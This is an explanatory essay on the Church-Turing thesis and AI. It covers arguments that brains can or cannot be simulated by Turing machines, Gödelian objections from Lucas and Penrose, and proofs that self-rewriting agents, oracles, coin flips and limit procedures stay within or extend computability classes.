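The original Church-Turing thesis is not about neurons, so it does not by itself imply that a Turing machine can simulate the brain. That conclusion requires either the physical Church-Turing thesis, which is still open, or the narrower claim that brains do nothing a Turing machine can't simulate.

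Well-known philosophers have missed this. In 1992 John Searle asked whether a computer could simulate the operations of the brain, and said the answer was "demonstrably 'Yes'". He thought this followed "trivially" from Church's thesis, which he took to mean that a computer can simulate anything that one can describe precisely enough as a set of steps. That claim is false if any precisely described step counts, because one can describe an accelerating Turing machine precisely, and no ordinary Turing machine can reproduce all of its answers. The thesis does apply to steps that a clerk could carry out, but it is far from trivial that the brain works in such steps.

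Searle made this argument despite being one of the best-known critics of AI. He accepted that a computer could simulate the brain but denied that the simulation would understand anything, just as a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, replies that some of what a computer does is more than simulation. A program that composes in the style of Bach writes real music, whether or not the music is good. Searle's objection does not weaken the argument for tasks like this, where the result is what matters.

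Paul and Patricia Churchland came closer in 1983. They supplied the missing premise by assuming, "with some safety", that what the mind-brain does is computable, and concluded that a computer could in principle simulate the mind-brain. Their 1990 article shows why they thought the assumption safe. They wrote that, by Turing's results, a standard computer with the right program and enough memory and time can compute "any rule-governed input-output function". An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article points out that Turing's results imply the opposite. The halting problem is a counterexample, because a simple rule determines every answer but no Turing machine gets them all right. A brain might therefore respond to its surroundings in a lawful way and still do something that no Turing machine can.

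In 1991, Daniel Dennett wrote that Turing had proved that the universal machine "can compute any function that any computer, with any architecture, can compute". Turing proved only that it can compute any function that any *Turing machine* can compute. Dennett's claim doesn't mention brains, but to anyone who believes it and calls the brain a computer, mathematics will seem to have settled whether a machine can match the human mind.

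Even if science will one day explain the brain, the Church-Turing thesis doesn't show that a machine can match the human mind, because a scientific explanation can contain uncomputable functions. The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird argued in 1987 that if consciousness is scientifically explicable and the thesis is correct, then a program could at least model consciousness, as programs model the weather. His conclusion follows only if the explanation is computable, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody knows whether a completed neuroscience will need uncomputable functions.

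Copeland calls this common mistake the Church-Turing fallacy. *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?* describes how it was printed under the name of Piccinini, one of its critics. A 2006 encyclopedia of the philosophy of science published an entry on AI, signed by him, which said that computers can reproduce mental processes if Turing's thesis is correct. Piccinini's text had a second condition, that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts were also right that mental processes are computations. This condition was the only part of the argument about the mind. Someone deleted it during editing and merged the two sentences, and Piccinini never saw page proofs.

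### The argument with its missing premise

A better version of the argument leaves out the original thesis altogether:

1. Everything that people can do intellectually depends on physical processes in their brains and bodies.
2. A Turing machine can simulate those processes closely enough to do the same intellectual tasks.
3. Therefore some program can do every intellectual task that people can do.

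Someone who believes in an immaterial soul may reject the first premise. The second would follow from the physical thesis but is much weaker. It is only about the brain, so it could be true even if rotating black holes made hypercomputers possible. The simulation can also leave out anything in the brain that doesn't affect thinking.

The evidence for the second premise comes from physics and neuroscience. Nerve cells signal by letting charged atoms through their membranes and by releasing chemicals, and as far as anyone knows, ordinary equations describe these processes. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the nerve impulse. Huxley had solved them on a hand-cranked calculator, doing the work of a human computer, so rote calculation can simulate at least this part of the brain's activity. The nerve impulse is only one part of what a brain does, but neuroscientists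 have not found a part that would need anything other than this kind of calculation.

The problem of continuous quantities, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises against simulating physical systems in general, doesn't seem serious for brains. People keep thinking when their temperature rises by a tenth of a degree, which disturbs every cell in the brain far more than a rounding error in the thirtieth decimal place would. Small errors might still grow, so that a simulation of a particular person soon has different thoughts from the original, much as a weather forecast drifts from the actual weather. This would matter to someone who wanted a copy of that person, but it matters much less for AI, because the simulation would still think as a person might have thought.

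The argument also shows only that a suitable program exists, not how to find it. The program might be too slow to be useful, since neither the physical thesis nor the premise about brains sets a limit on time. The brain is better evidence on speed. It is a physical object the size of a cauliflower, and it does what the human mind does in real time, though that speed may require hardware unlike today's chips.

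### How AI leaders argue

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has argued several times that a machine should be able to match the human mind, usually stating the premise that the brain does nothing non-computable. In *The promise of AI with Demis Hassabis*, a Google DeepMind interview from the early 2020s, he described the human brain as proof that general intelligence can exist. He said it should be possible to mimic the brain's functions on a Turing machine "unless you think there's something non-computable in the brain", and that he knew of no evidence that there is.

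Hassabis was more explicit about the physics in July 2025. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, he said that he and Penrose have often discussed whether the brain relies on quantum mechanics, and that they "cordially disagree". Penrose has worked with neuroscientists to look for quantum effects in the brain, but Hassabis said that, as far as he knew, they had found nothing convincing. He bet that the brain mostly does classical computing, which would mean a classical computer could mimic it. He left open whether feeling conscious might depend on what a brain is made of.

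In *The Future of Intelligence*, a December 2025 conversation with the mathematician Hannah Fry, Hassabis went further and guessed that Turing machines might be able to model everything in the universe. He said that he was working on that basis "until physics shows me otherwise". His guess is close to the physical thesis, and he was right to treat it as a guess. But he also said that if the brain uses quantum effects, classical machines will never have them. This concedes too much, because a classical machine can simulate ordinary quantum effects, though perhaps slowly. To show that a Turing machine can't simulate the brain, Penrose needs the brain to use a process that no computer can simulate at any speed.

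Some of Hassabis's evidence is about speed rather than computability. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) notes that an average protein could fold into roughly 10<sup>300</sup> shapes, far too many to try one by one. DeepMind's AlphaFold nevertheless predicts the right shape within seconds, because it has learned patterns from about 150,000 known structures. This is good evidence that classical computers can model more of nature in a reasonable time than many people expected. But a Turing machine with no time limit could try every shape, so AlphaFold's success is not evidence about what is computable.

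In the same conversation, Hassabis calls the brain "a biological approximation to a Turing machine", which in theory could learn anything computable. That may well be true, but it means that brains can do what Turing machines can, and the case for AI depends on the converse, that Turing machines can do what brains can. Even a brain with an uncomputable process in it could follow a Turing machine's table of instructions.

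Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and later of Safe Superintelligence, gave a shorter version in June 2025 in a speech to graduates at the University of Toronto, where he was to receive an honorary doctorate (Kalvapalle, 2025). He offered what he called a one-sentence summary of why AI will be able to do everything people can. "The brain is a biological computer," he said, and he asked why a digital computer could not do the same things (The Decoder, *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life*).

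The answer depends on what "computer" means. If a biological computer is something that a Turing machine can imitate, then a digital computer can do the same things, but Sutskever has assumed what he set out to show. If it is only something that processes information, his conclusion does not follow without further argument. Piccinini, for example, holds that the brain computes in a more general sense than Turing's. Sutskever's sentence is a fair summary of a view that many AI researchers hold, but the reasons for believing it have to come from neuroscience.

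### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The best-known argument on the other side comes from *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a 1961 paper by the Oxford philosopher John Lucas (not the Lucas who traced the history of the halting problem). The argument begins by supposing that some machine is an exact model of a mathematician's mind.

1. The machine follows fixed rules, so the statements it can prove are the theorems of some formal system. Call the system F.
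2. If F is consistent and contains elementary arithmetic, Gödel's method produces a sentence G which says, in effect, "F does not prove this sentence".
3. A consistent F cannot prove G. Since that is just what G says, G is true.
4. The mathematician can follow this reasoning, and so can see that G is true.
5. The mathematician can therefore establish something that the machine cannot, and the machine was not an exact model after all.

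Adding G to the machine's axioms does not solve the problem, because the enlarged system has a new sentence of the same kind. Lucas therefore treated the argument as a standing challenge in which his opponents could propose any machine and he would look for a truth that it could not prove.

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose took up the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and reworked it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), using programs instead of formal systems. Suppose that a program A contains every method by which mathematicians can establish that a computation never stops. A halts when it has established this, and it never makes a mistake. As in the halting proof, a second program, K, uses A to check whether a given program runs forever on its own text, and K stops only if A establishes that it does. K is then run on its own text. If K stopped, A would have established that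 K never stops, which would be a mistake. So K never stops, and A never establishes this. But we have just established it, so A does not contain all our methods.

Lucas and Penrose both rely on the Church-Turing thesis to get from "no Turing machine can do this" to "nobody can do this by following a mechanical procedure". They conclude that mathematicians don't work only by following such procedures. Penrose thinks that the brain also uses an uncomputable process, which a future theory uniting quantum mechanics with gravity will describe. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he has proposed that this process takes place in microtubules, which are tiny protein tubes inside cells. Most physicists and neuroscientists are unconvinced. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that the quantum states it requires would last less than a trillionth of a second in a warm brain, while nerve cells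 take around a thousandth of a second to fire. Hameroff and others have disputed his figures.

### Nobody can vouch for their own consistency

The weak point is the fourth step, where the mathematician sees that G is true. The mathematician can prove only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and the machine can prove that too. Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must also know that F is consistent. Since F by assumption contains all of the mathematician's own reasoning, the argument works only if mathematicians can establish that their own reasoning is consistent.

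People can prove that some familiar systems are consistent. Gerhard Gentzen did this for elementary arithmetic in 1936, using methods that go somewhat beyond it, but a machine given the same methods can prove the same thing. The system F would be far less familiar, because it would have to reproduce everything that goes into a mathematician's judgement, perhaps by simulating some 86 billion neurons. Nobody could tell by reading the code whether it would ever contradict itself.

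Logicians have also proposed systems that turned out to be inconsistent. Gottlob Frege spent decades deriving arithmetic from what he took to be obvious laws of logic, until Bertrand Russell showed him in 1902 that the laws contradict each other. Church published a system of logic in the early 1930s, and his students Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser proved it inconsistent in 1935, though the part known as the lambda calculus survived.

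Lucas regarded human inconsistencies as slips, not as part of the system, because an inconsistent formal system proves every statement, including that 0 equals 1, whereas people who run into a contradiction correct themselves. But a program can also withdraw a claim when it finds a contradiction. Gödel's theorem applies to a machine that lists the theorems of a fixed, consistent system and never takes one back. It does not prevent a fallible program from correctly asserting G. Turing made much the same point in a 1947 lecture: "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent."

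In 1962, C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. If he doesn't, it is true, and everyone else can say so without contradiction. This doesn't show that everyone else has a better mind than Lucas. By the same reasoning, a person who can see a truth that a certain machine cannot prove need not be more powerful than the machine.

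Penrose's conclusion in 1994 was more careful than Lucas's. He argued that mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound" algorithm, which leaves open that they use one whose soundness they cannot know, or one that sometimes goes wrong. He gave reasons for thinking both options implausible, but those reasons are not mathematical proofs. Gödel was also cautious. In a 1951 lecture, he concluded only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve. He hoped the first was true but did not claim to have proved it.

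### If the brain does something uncomputable

Even if Penrose is right, that would not rule out AI, as the philosopher David Chalmers points out in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). Penrose thinks that the uncomputable process brains use is physical, so engineers might build artificial systems that use it too. Such a system would not be a Turing machine, but an AI does not have to be one.

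This seems right, but it doesn't show that engineers would succeed, since nobody has identified the process and it might be very hard to reproduce outside living cells. It also wouldn't persuade Lucas, who denied that minds are mechanisms of any kind. Still, it means that Penrose's argument, if it worked, would count against digital computers and not against intelligent machines in general.

### Machines that prove theorems

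AI systems have become good at mathematics. Hassabis and Manyika mention that a version of Google's Gemini reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best high-school students. By the end of 2026, AI systems had also proved famous conjectures that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades.

These machine proofs do not refute Lucas or Penrose, however famous the conjectures they settle. Logicians have known since the 1930s that a Turing machine that lists every possible proof from a set of axioms will eventually reach any statement that follows from them. Penrose claims that people can establish truths that a given machine never could, however long it ran.

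The proofs do weaken the informal case for an uncomputable ingredient. In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose described a chess position in which the computer Deep Thought captured a rook and threw away a draw that any human beginner could have held. He took the blunder as a sign that the computer did not understand the game. If such failures are evidence for his view, a program's successes must be evidence against it. Mathematicians find deep proofs by sensing which ideas are promising, since listing all possible proofs would take far too long. This sense was the most natural candidate for an insight that computers lack. A program that finds such proofs must also have some way of picking out promising ideas.

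Hassabis explains intuition as knowledge that the brain has picked up from experience and cannot put into words. He says it "is not magic" and that an AI system could eventually model it. The new proofs fit this explanation well, but they don't show that the brain gets its results by computation, because a machine may reach the same theorem by another route. They also concern questions that people had already asked, so they don't test the ability to come up with meaningful new conjectures. Early in 2026 Hassabis thought that coming up with a conjecture as meaningful as the Riemann hypothesis was much harder than solving a difficult problem.

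### Brains as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue against human-level AI without using Gödel. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out the reasoning of their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, which in short is this:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to write software that emulates the brain.
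3. Such software requires a mathematical model that predicts what the brain will do.
4. Nobody can build a model of that kind for a complex system.
5. Therefore human-level AI is impossible.

They call a system complex if its behaviour is lost when averaged over space and time, and depends on more of its history than the last step or two. They conclude that no predictive model can fit the data from such a system.

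Rapaport objects to the idea that AI has to emulate the brain. Most researchers want a machine that does what people do, by whatever method. There is no standard brain to copy, and human abilities cover a range, so a machine only has to fall within that range. He also thinks that Landgrebe and Smith ask for too much accuracy. They want self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability a mathematical proof provides, which human drivers don't have. A car that had fewer serious accidents than people do would be good enough.

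Rapaport's most important objection concerns the fourth step. Landgrebe and Smith write that complex systems do not meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model". To prove impossibility, they would also have to rule out unknown types, and they don't. Rapaport adds that the specialists they cite on complex systems disagree with them and describe such systems as algorithmic.

The argument also treats prediction and simulation as the same thing. Weather models produce realistic storms, though they cannot predict whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next year. Similarly, a program could behave like a person without predicting what any actual person will do. Language is a good test of the argument because Landgrebe and Smith consider mastering it both necessary and sufficient for human-level AI, and they held that no adequate training material for it could exist. Language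 models have since learned to converse fluently from large samples of text, although nobody can predict how a given conversation between two people will go.

If Landgrebe and Smith mean that no program could simulate a brain, even with unlimited length and running time, they are denying the physical thesis and would need evidence from physics. If they mean only that people will never write such a program, they are making a forecast about engineering, and the Church-Turing thesis has no bearing on it.

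Rapaport holds that there is no known logical or mathematical reason to think that AI will not succeed. He thinks that only a logical or mathematical argument could show that some part of thinking is uncomputable, and that none has won general acceptance, as the proof about the halting problem has. He seems right that no such reason is known. His claim that only such an argument could settle the matter needs qualifying, because mathematics can prove that a function is uncomputable but not that anybody's brain computes it. Showing that would take an experiment, and so far no experiment has given a reason to think that a brain computes such a function.

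## Can a program rewrite itself into a more powerful kind of computer?

A program that rewrites itself may become far more useful, but rewriting alone will never let it solve a problem that no Turing machine can solve. A Turing machine can imitate the whole process, including the rewriting, no matter how often the program changes or which parts it changes. The program could get past this limit only if it received outside answers that no Turing machine can compute, or if a problem counted as solved even when nobody could tell that it was.

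### A clerk whose instructions change

A Turing machine's table of rules never changes, so a program that changes its own rules might seem to fall outside the thesis. According to Burgin's *The Rise and Fall of the Church-Turing Thesis*, Kleene conjectured in a 1958 lecture that a procedure able to change its own program while running could go beyond what the thesis allows.

But the 1936 paper already describes a worker whose instructions change at every step. The forgetful clerk works from a note that explains how to do one step and write the next note. One note might begin a long multiplication, and a later one might abandon that method for a better one. Turing combined the note and the symbols on the tape into a single string, the "state formula", and assumed that a fixed rule, expressible in first-order logic, relates each string to the one before. A machine can then write out the whole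 series of strings, however much the notes change, as long as the clerk's way of reading them stays the same.

A self-rewriting program replaces its own rules, and the universal machine is based on a similar idea. Turing first imagined a machine with another machine's rules written inside it. He remarked that if one could replace those rules with others, the result would be "something very akin to the universal machine".

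### One machine that runs every version

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) proves a theorem of this kind for AI agents. Lu describes an agent by its complete state at a given moment, a finite text that includes the program that solves problems, the memory and stored data, the training procedure, the tests that compare versions, and the "improver" that writes new versions. The improver may replace any part of the agent, including itself. The theorem assumes that a Turing machine can compute each state from the one before, which is true of any agent that runs on an ordinary computer without outside help.

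Suppose that such an agent eventually gives the right yes-or-no answer to every question in some infinite family. The theorem is that a single, unchanging Turing machine can do so too. The proof is short:

1. Write the agent's starting state on the tape of a universal machine, together with the question.
2. Let the machine work out the agent's next state and write it in place of the old one. If the agent has just changed its improver, the new text contains the new improver. For the machine this is no different from a change in a stored number.
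3. Repeat this until the agent reaches a state in which it has given its final answer, and print that answer.
4. By assumption, the agent gets there after a finite number of steps, whatever the question. The machine therefore always stops, and its answer is the agent's.

Take, for example, a very simple agent whose state consists of a number and a rule. It starts with the number 1 and the rule "add 1", and it switches to the rule "double" once the number reaches 3. Its successive states are

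(1, add 1), (2, add 1), (3, double), (6, double), (12, double), …

The agent has changed its rule, but one fixed procedure produces the whole series. That procedure applies the written rule to the number, then writes "double" as the new rule if the result is at least 3. If the agent also changed how it chose rules, its state would need a third entry, and the procedure would be longer but still fixed.

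The theorem holds for any number of rewrites, even if that number differs from one question to the next. It also covers the agent's successors, because any version the agent produces after a finite number of steps is an ordinary program. The agent therefore can't solve an uncomputable problem by handing it to a better version.

A program can work on its own complete text without containing an endless series of copies of itself. Kleene showed this long before 1958 with what logicians call the recursion theorem. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the theorem to construct a program that recovers its own text, simulates itself for a limited number of steps, scores the result, and outputs a modified successor. This program is still an ordinary computable one, and its text has two parts, a working part and a coded description of the working part. The program gets its complete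 text by decoding the description and joining the decoded text to the description.

Lu points out that if a self-rewriting agent solved the halting problem, the Turing machine that imitates the agent would solve it too, which no Turing machine can do. An agent may still settle more and more cases as it rewrites itself, but no version will settle them all. Kleene's conjecture was therefore wrong. Burgin reports having disproved it in 1992 by showing that "reflexive" Turing machines, which change their own programs, compute only what ordinary Turing machines compute. Reflexive machines can still be much more efficient.

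The proof requires the same starting agent for all the questions. For any single question, some program prints the right answer, so if somebody could pick a different agent for each question, picking the right agent would amount to answering the question.

### Better at the task, but in the same class

A computability class is the set of problems that programs can solve with unlimited time and memory and access to a given source of answers. For programs with no outside source, it is the set of problems that Turing machines can solve. The simulation theorem means that an agent can't leave its class by rewriting itself, but it could still improve a great deal within that class.

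Lu illustrates this with an agent that builds a growing table of answers. The problem can be any yes-or-no problem that a Turing machine can solve, such as whether a given number is prime, and the agent starts with a slow method that works for every number. In each round, it uses the slow method on one more number and adds the answer to the table. After a million rounds, it can look up the answer for any of the first million numbers. In a timed test, later versions would beat earlier ones by an ever larger margin. But the slow method could already solve every case given enough time, so the class has stayed the same.

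Confusing ability with class leads to bad arguments against self-improvement. In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, Yampolskiy argues that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program can't solve a problem until it rewrites itself. The original program did the rewriting, so the rewriting could count as part of its solution. The program could therefore solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption. Yampolskiy concludes that an agent able to produce a more intelligent agent would already be as capable as the agent it produces.

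This argument is valid if "can solve" means "would solve eventually, with unlimited time and permission to change itself". In that sense, it is close to the simulation theorem. In the ordinary sense of "can solve", the argument fails, because it would also imply that a child who will work out a puzzle next week can already solve it today.

Yampolskiy also reports Mahoney's result that self-rewriting adds little algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given text. Producing the millionth version in a chain of self-rewrites requires only the first version and the number one million, which takes about 20 bits to write down. The complexity of the versions can therefore grow only about as fast as the number of digits in the version number. Yampolskiy takes this to mean that a self-improving system could gain very little knowledge in practice.

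The table of primes shows why this doesn't follow. A short program can produce a table with a million entries, so the table contains almost no information in Mahoney's sense, but keeping it saves the work of computing it again. Mahoney's result does show that a program without outside input can't acquire facts that were never implicit in it.

### Answers from outside

The general form of the theorem allows for this. In his doctoral thesis, published in 1939, Turing introduced the oracle, an outside source of answers that a program may consult while it runs. The program submits a number, and the oracle correctly reports in a single step whether that number belongs to a particular set. The mathematics doesn't depend on how the oracle gets its answers.

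Each oracle defines a class of functions that a machine can compute with access to it. Lu proves that an agent with a given oracle stays in that oracle's class, however it rewrites itself. The proof is the same as before, except that the machine imitating the agent passes the agent's queries to the oracle.

An oracle for the halting problem would immediately enlarge the class of problems an agent can solve, without any self-improvement. In Lu's example, the agent only forwards each question to the oracle and reports the answer, so its code is trivial and never changes. Rewriting the code, however brilliantly, doesn't enlarge that class. Even with the oracle, the agent couldn't solve the halting problem for programs *that may consult the same oracle*, because the usual proof still applies line by line.

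Mathematics can't rule out that someone will one day find a device that computes what no Turing machine can. Sicard-Ramírez (2024), in *Hypercomputation*, quotes a 1958 passage in which Martin Davis imagined receiving one from "some extraterrestrial visitor", but added that there were fairly convincing reasons to believe this would never happen. AI systems do get data, random numbers and tools from outside, but these extend what the systems can compute, in the formal sense, only if no Turing machine could have computed the answers they provide.

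### Training data

Training data can't extend the class of computable functions, because any set of training data is finite and a program can contain it. This holds even if the data includes the correct halting answers for a trillion programs, since infinitely many others would remain. *Turing or Cantor* (Eberbach, 2026) is wrong to give finite random sequences as an example of something uncomputable, because for any finite sequence there is a program that contains it and prints it.

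But data can supply information that calculation can't. Lu describes an agent meant to pursue whichever of two goals a person has privately chosen, when everything else the agent can observe is the same in both cases. No amount of intelligence would let the agent be sure of pursuing the right goal, but a truthful one-bit message would, and the agent could act on it from then on. Much of what an AI system learns from text is information of this kind. The name of Peru's capital is trivial to compute, in the sense that a short program prints it, but a program that has had no contact with the world can't determine which short program that is.

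The case is different if the data never end. Suppose someone sends the agent one bit a day, and the bit on day *n* records whether the *n*th program halts. A program could contain the first million of these bits, but the endless series is an oracle for the halting problem, although a slow one, because the agent has to wait until day *n* for the *n*th answer. The agent becomes a more powerful kind of computer only because of the sender, who would have to know the answers.

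### Coin flips

An endless series of random coin flips, like the record of radioactive decays, is almost certainly uncomputable, but a program with a coin can print it by copying down the flips. Formally, the coin enlarges the class of sequences a program can print, but for any uncomputable problem chosen in advance, the probability that the flips would help solve it is zero.

To see why coins don't help, suppose that a coin-flipping program gives the right answer to every question at least two times out of three. An ordinary program can get the same answers without a coin:

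1. It goes through every possible sequence of *n* flips, and follows the coin-flipping program for *n* steps with each of them.
2. It counts the share of sequences that led to "yes" and the share that led to "no".
3. If one of the shares is more than half, it prints that answer. Otherwise it starts again with a larger *n*.

The right answer's share eventually passes one half, while the wrong answer's share can never exceed one third, so the ordinary program is always right. Any advantage of the coin is therefore in speed or convenience. The ordinary program is hopelessly slow, because there are about 10<sup>15</sup> sequences of 50 flips.

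In 1936 Turing described choice machines, which stop at certain points and wait for an outside operator to make an arbitrary choice. Such a machine is a natural way to search for proofs, but Turing noted that an automatic machine can do the same job by trying every sequence of choices in turn. Eberbach nevertheless lists choice machines among the models that go beyond Turing machines. They would do so only if the operator's choices followed an uncomputable pattern, which would make the operator an oracle.

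### Tools and the outside world

Calculators, compilers and other AI models are programs, so a Turing machine can imitate an agent together with all its software tools. Lu works this out for a language model with fixed weights, a fixed rule for choosing each word and a time limit on every reply. The model's replies, including its mistakes, form a computable function, so consulting it can't enable an agent to compute anything a Turing machine can't. A model that was always right about an uncomputable problem could not be a program.

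Sensors, experiments and conversations with people bring in answers that did not come from a program. Lu treats the environment as an oracle whose answers may depend on everything the agent has done so far. If the physical Church-Turing thesis is true, no finite part of the world gives answers that a Turing machine could not compute, apart from random events. The world would still supply information that no program in a sealed computer can work out, such as the current weather outside.

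If the physical Church-Turing thesis is false in a way that people can use, the world might contain a real oracle. A self-improving agent that had become very good at physics might be the first to find it. Connecting itself to the oracle would expand the class of functions the agent can compute, but a much simpler program connected to the same oracle would gain just as much.

The agent could not discover the oracle by testing alone. Lu points out that any finite list of yes-or-no answers is compatible with a computable source, since a program can contain the list. The list is also compatible with a source as powerful as a halting oracle, since changing finitely many of the oracle's answers to match the list leaves it just as powerful. As with any hypercomputer, trust in the oracle would have to come from a well-tested theory.

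Interaction and evolution take a program beyond Turing machines only if the other party, or whatever selects the program's successors, provides something uncomputable. Some computer scientists think that interaction alone is enough. *Definability as Hypercomputational Effect* quotes the view that Turing's paradigm "may no longer be fully appropriate" for present-day computing, and Eberbach names interaction, evolution and infinity as three ways past it. A textbook Turing machine starts each run with a clean tape, so it is a poor picture of a program that talks to its users for years and remembers what they told it. But a Turing machine that keeps its tape between messages can do all of this.

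### Answers that the machine may take back

So far, we have counted a program as solving a problem only if it gives a final answer to every question. A system that keeps improving forever might keep revising its answers and never give a final one. Revising its answers this way brings it closer to passing Turing's limit than anything else it can do without outside help.

In 1965 the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published papers on this idea by Mark Gold and Hilary Putnam in the same issue. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, relaxed the usual requirements in two ways. The procedure may change its answer any finite number of times, and nobody needs to be able to tell when it has finished. Only the last answer has to be right, so somebody who always trusts the latest answer will be right from some point on.

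By this standard an ordinary computer can solve the halting problem. It follows the steps of the accelerating machine at ordinary speed, answering "no" at first and changing this to "yes" if the program halts. Three programs might go like this:

| What the program in fact does | Answer after 10 steps | Answer after a billion steps | Answer after ten trillion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halts at step 5 | yes | yes | yes |
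| Halts at step one trillion | no | no | yes |
| Never halts | no | no | no |

After a billion steps, the last two programs have the same answer, which is wrong for one of them. A user who keeps waiting will eventually discover the error. The answer for the program that never halts has been right from the start, but no amount of waiting will confirm it.

Putnam proved that the problems one can solve in this way are exactly those that a program with a halting oracle could solve outright. Such a program can run any procedure that revises its answers and, after each step, ask the oracle whether a search for a later change would ever succeed. If it would not, the current answer is final. In the other direction, a program can replace the oracle with the provisional answers described above and start again whenever one of them changes. It needs only finitely many answers, so eventually they are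 all right and its own result stops changing. Logicians call this equivalence the Limit Lemma, and *On the arithmetical complexity of models* credits it to Joseph Shoenfield.

An agent that revises its answers forever could therefore end up right about every case of the halting problem, in the sense that each answer is wrong for only a finite time. This doesn't conflict with the simulation theorem, because the agent is never right about all the cases at once.

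The gain disappears as soon as a program can determine when to stop. Lu argues that if a second program could always pick a moment at which the current answer was right, an ordinary Turing machine could run both programs, wait for that moment and print the answer. The problem would then have been computable already. Engineers often stop a system when its score hasn't improved for several rounds. Such a rule may work very well, but it is also a program, so for an uncomputable problem it must sometimes go wrong. The same difficulty underlies Lu's results on certifying what an agent has learned.

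Only the endless revision adds power. Adding levels, with one program improving the improver and another improving that one, does not, because even a thousand levels form a finite program, which the simulation theorem covers.

### Burgin's claim that the thesis is false

Burgin argues that procedures of this kind refute the Church-Turing thesis. He defines an "inductive" Turing machine, which takes the same kinds of steps as an ordinary one, but its result is whatever the output tape holds once the tape stops changing, even if the machine never stops running. By this definition, an inductive machine can solve the halting problem, which no ordinary Turing machine can solve.

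Burgin thinks the requirement that a machine stop is a prejudice from the time when computers printed a result and went on to the next job. An operating system works only while it keeps running, and a screen shows a result only while the computer is on.

These examples don't support his conclusion. An operating system may run for years, but it responds to each keystroke after a finite number of steps, and an ordinary Turing machine can imitate it. The machines in Turing's paper don't stop either, but each digit they print is final because Turing allowed them to erase only their rough notes. Burgin's machines can also take back their results, and they don't have to indicate that they have finished.

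An inductive machine also does nothing that a person can't do by rote. A clerk could write "no" on a sheet of paper, follow the program line by line, and replace the "no" with "yes" if the program halts. The clerk's answer, like the machine's, would eventually be right, but the clerk would not know that it was. The 1936 thesis compares Turing machines with such a clerk. The clerk and the machine can calculate the same things whether "calculate" means getting an answer that one can recognise as final or has Burgin's wider meaning. Burgin changes what counts as solving a problem but applies the change only to the machine.

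Burgin comes close to conceding this when he writes that the thesis can be proved from suitable axioms, one of which is that the result comes after a finite number of steps "and we know when it happens". Dropping that axiom gives inductive machines. Martin Davis objected in 2006 that logicians had understood the mathematics for decades, and that a result is useful only to someone who can recognise it as the result. His second point is slightly too strong, since people rely on weather forecasts and scientific theories that they expect to revise. But ordinary computers can already give revisable answers, so the usefulness of such answers is no reason to give up the thesis.

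### Wiedermann's argument against superintelligence

*A computability argument against superintelligence* (Wiedermann, 2012) uses similar ideas to argue that faster computers will not take machines beyond the human level. Unusually for such an argument, it grants that minds can be more powerful than Turing machines.

The argument uses the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts problems by the pattern of "there is" and "for every" needed to state them. A program halts if there is a step at which it stops. Anyone can check whether a program has stopped by a given step, so a single "there is" is enough, and the halting problem belongs to the first level, Σ<sub>1</sub>. Determining whether a program will print only finitely many digits is harder. In 1936 Turing asked the opposite question about his machines, whether they would print infinitely many. A program prints only finitely many digits if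 there is a step such that, for every later step, it prints nothing. This takes a "there is" followed by a "for every", so the problem belongs to the second level, Σ<sub>2</sub>, and even a halting oracle would not be enough to solve it. Gold's and Putnam's procedures solve the problems that are in Σ<sub>2</sub> and whose opposites are also in Σ<sub>2</sub>.

In outline, the argument is this:

1. Minds interact with their surroundings, evolve over generations, and have no fixed time limit. A good model of them is an endless series of finite machines, each of which keeps some of the states of the one before. There need not be any program that generates the series.
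2. Such a series can solve problems that no Turing machine can, including the halting problem.
3. Systems of this kind form an endless hierarchy of increasing power. Human-level intelligence is somewhere in it, with infinitely many levels above.
4. The power of human-level intelligence is at most Σ<sub>2</sub>.
5. Σ<sub>2</sub> contains problems whose difficulty grows faster than any computable function, so even exponential growth in computing power will not solve them.
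6. Therefore machines will not reach superintelligence.

The second step relies on an endless supply of well-chosen information. Suppose that, for every length *n*, the series eventually includes a machine that stores the longest-running program of length *n* that halts. To find out whether another program of that length halts, the machine runs both. If the other program is still running when the stored one stops, it will never halt. The stored programs exist, and each is a finite text, but no program can find them all. Wiedermann concedes that nobody knows a realistic way of getting them. Their existence therefore doesn't show that minds can determine which programs halt.

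Wiedermann illustrates the fifth step with the busy beaver problem, which is to find the longest run, in steps, of any Turing machine with *k* states and two symbols that starts on a blank tape and eventually halts. With five states the answer is 47,176,870. This was only the longest known run when he wrote, but an online collaboration proved in 2024 that it is the maximum. With six states the answer is more than 10<sup>2879</sup>. No computable function grows as fast as this sequence, so the fifth step is correct. But the people in the collaboration, who used computers, settled only one more case. People share with machines the inability to solve the whole problem, so it can't be what keeps machines from surpassing people.

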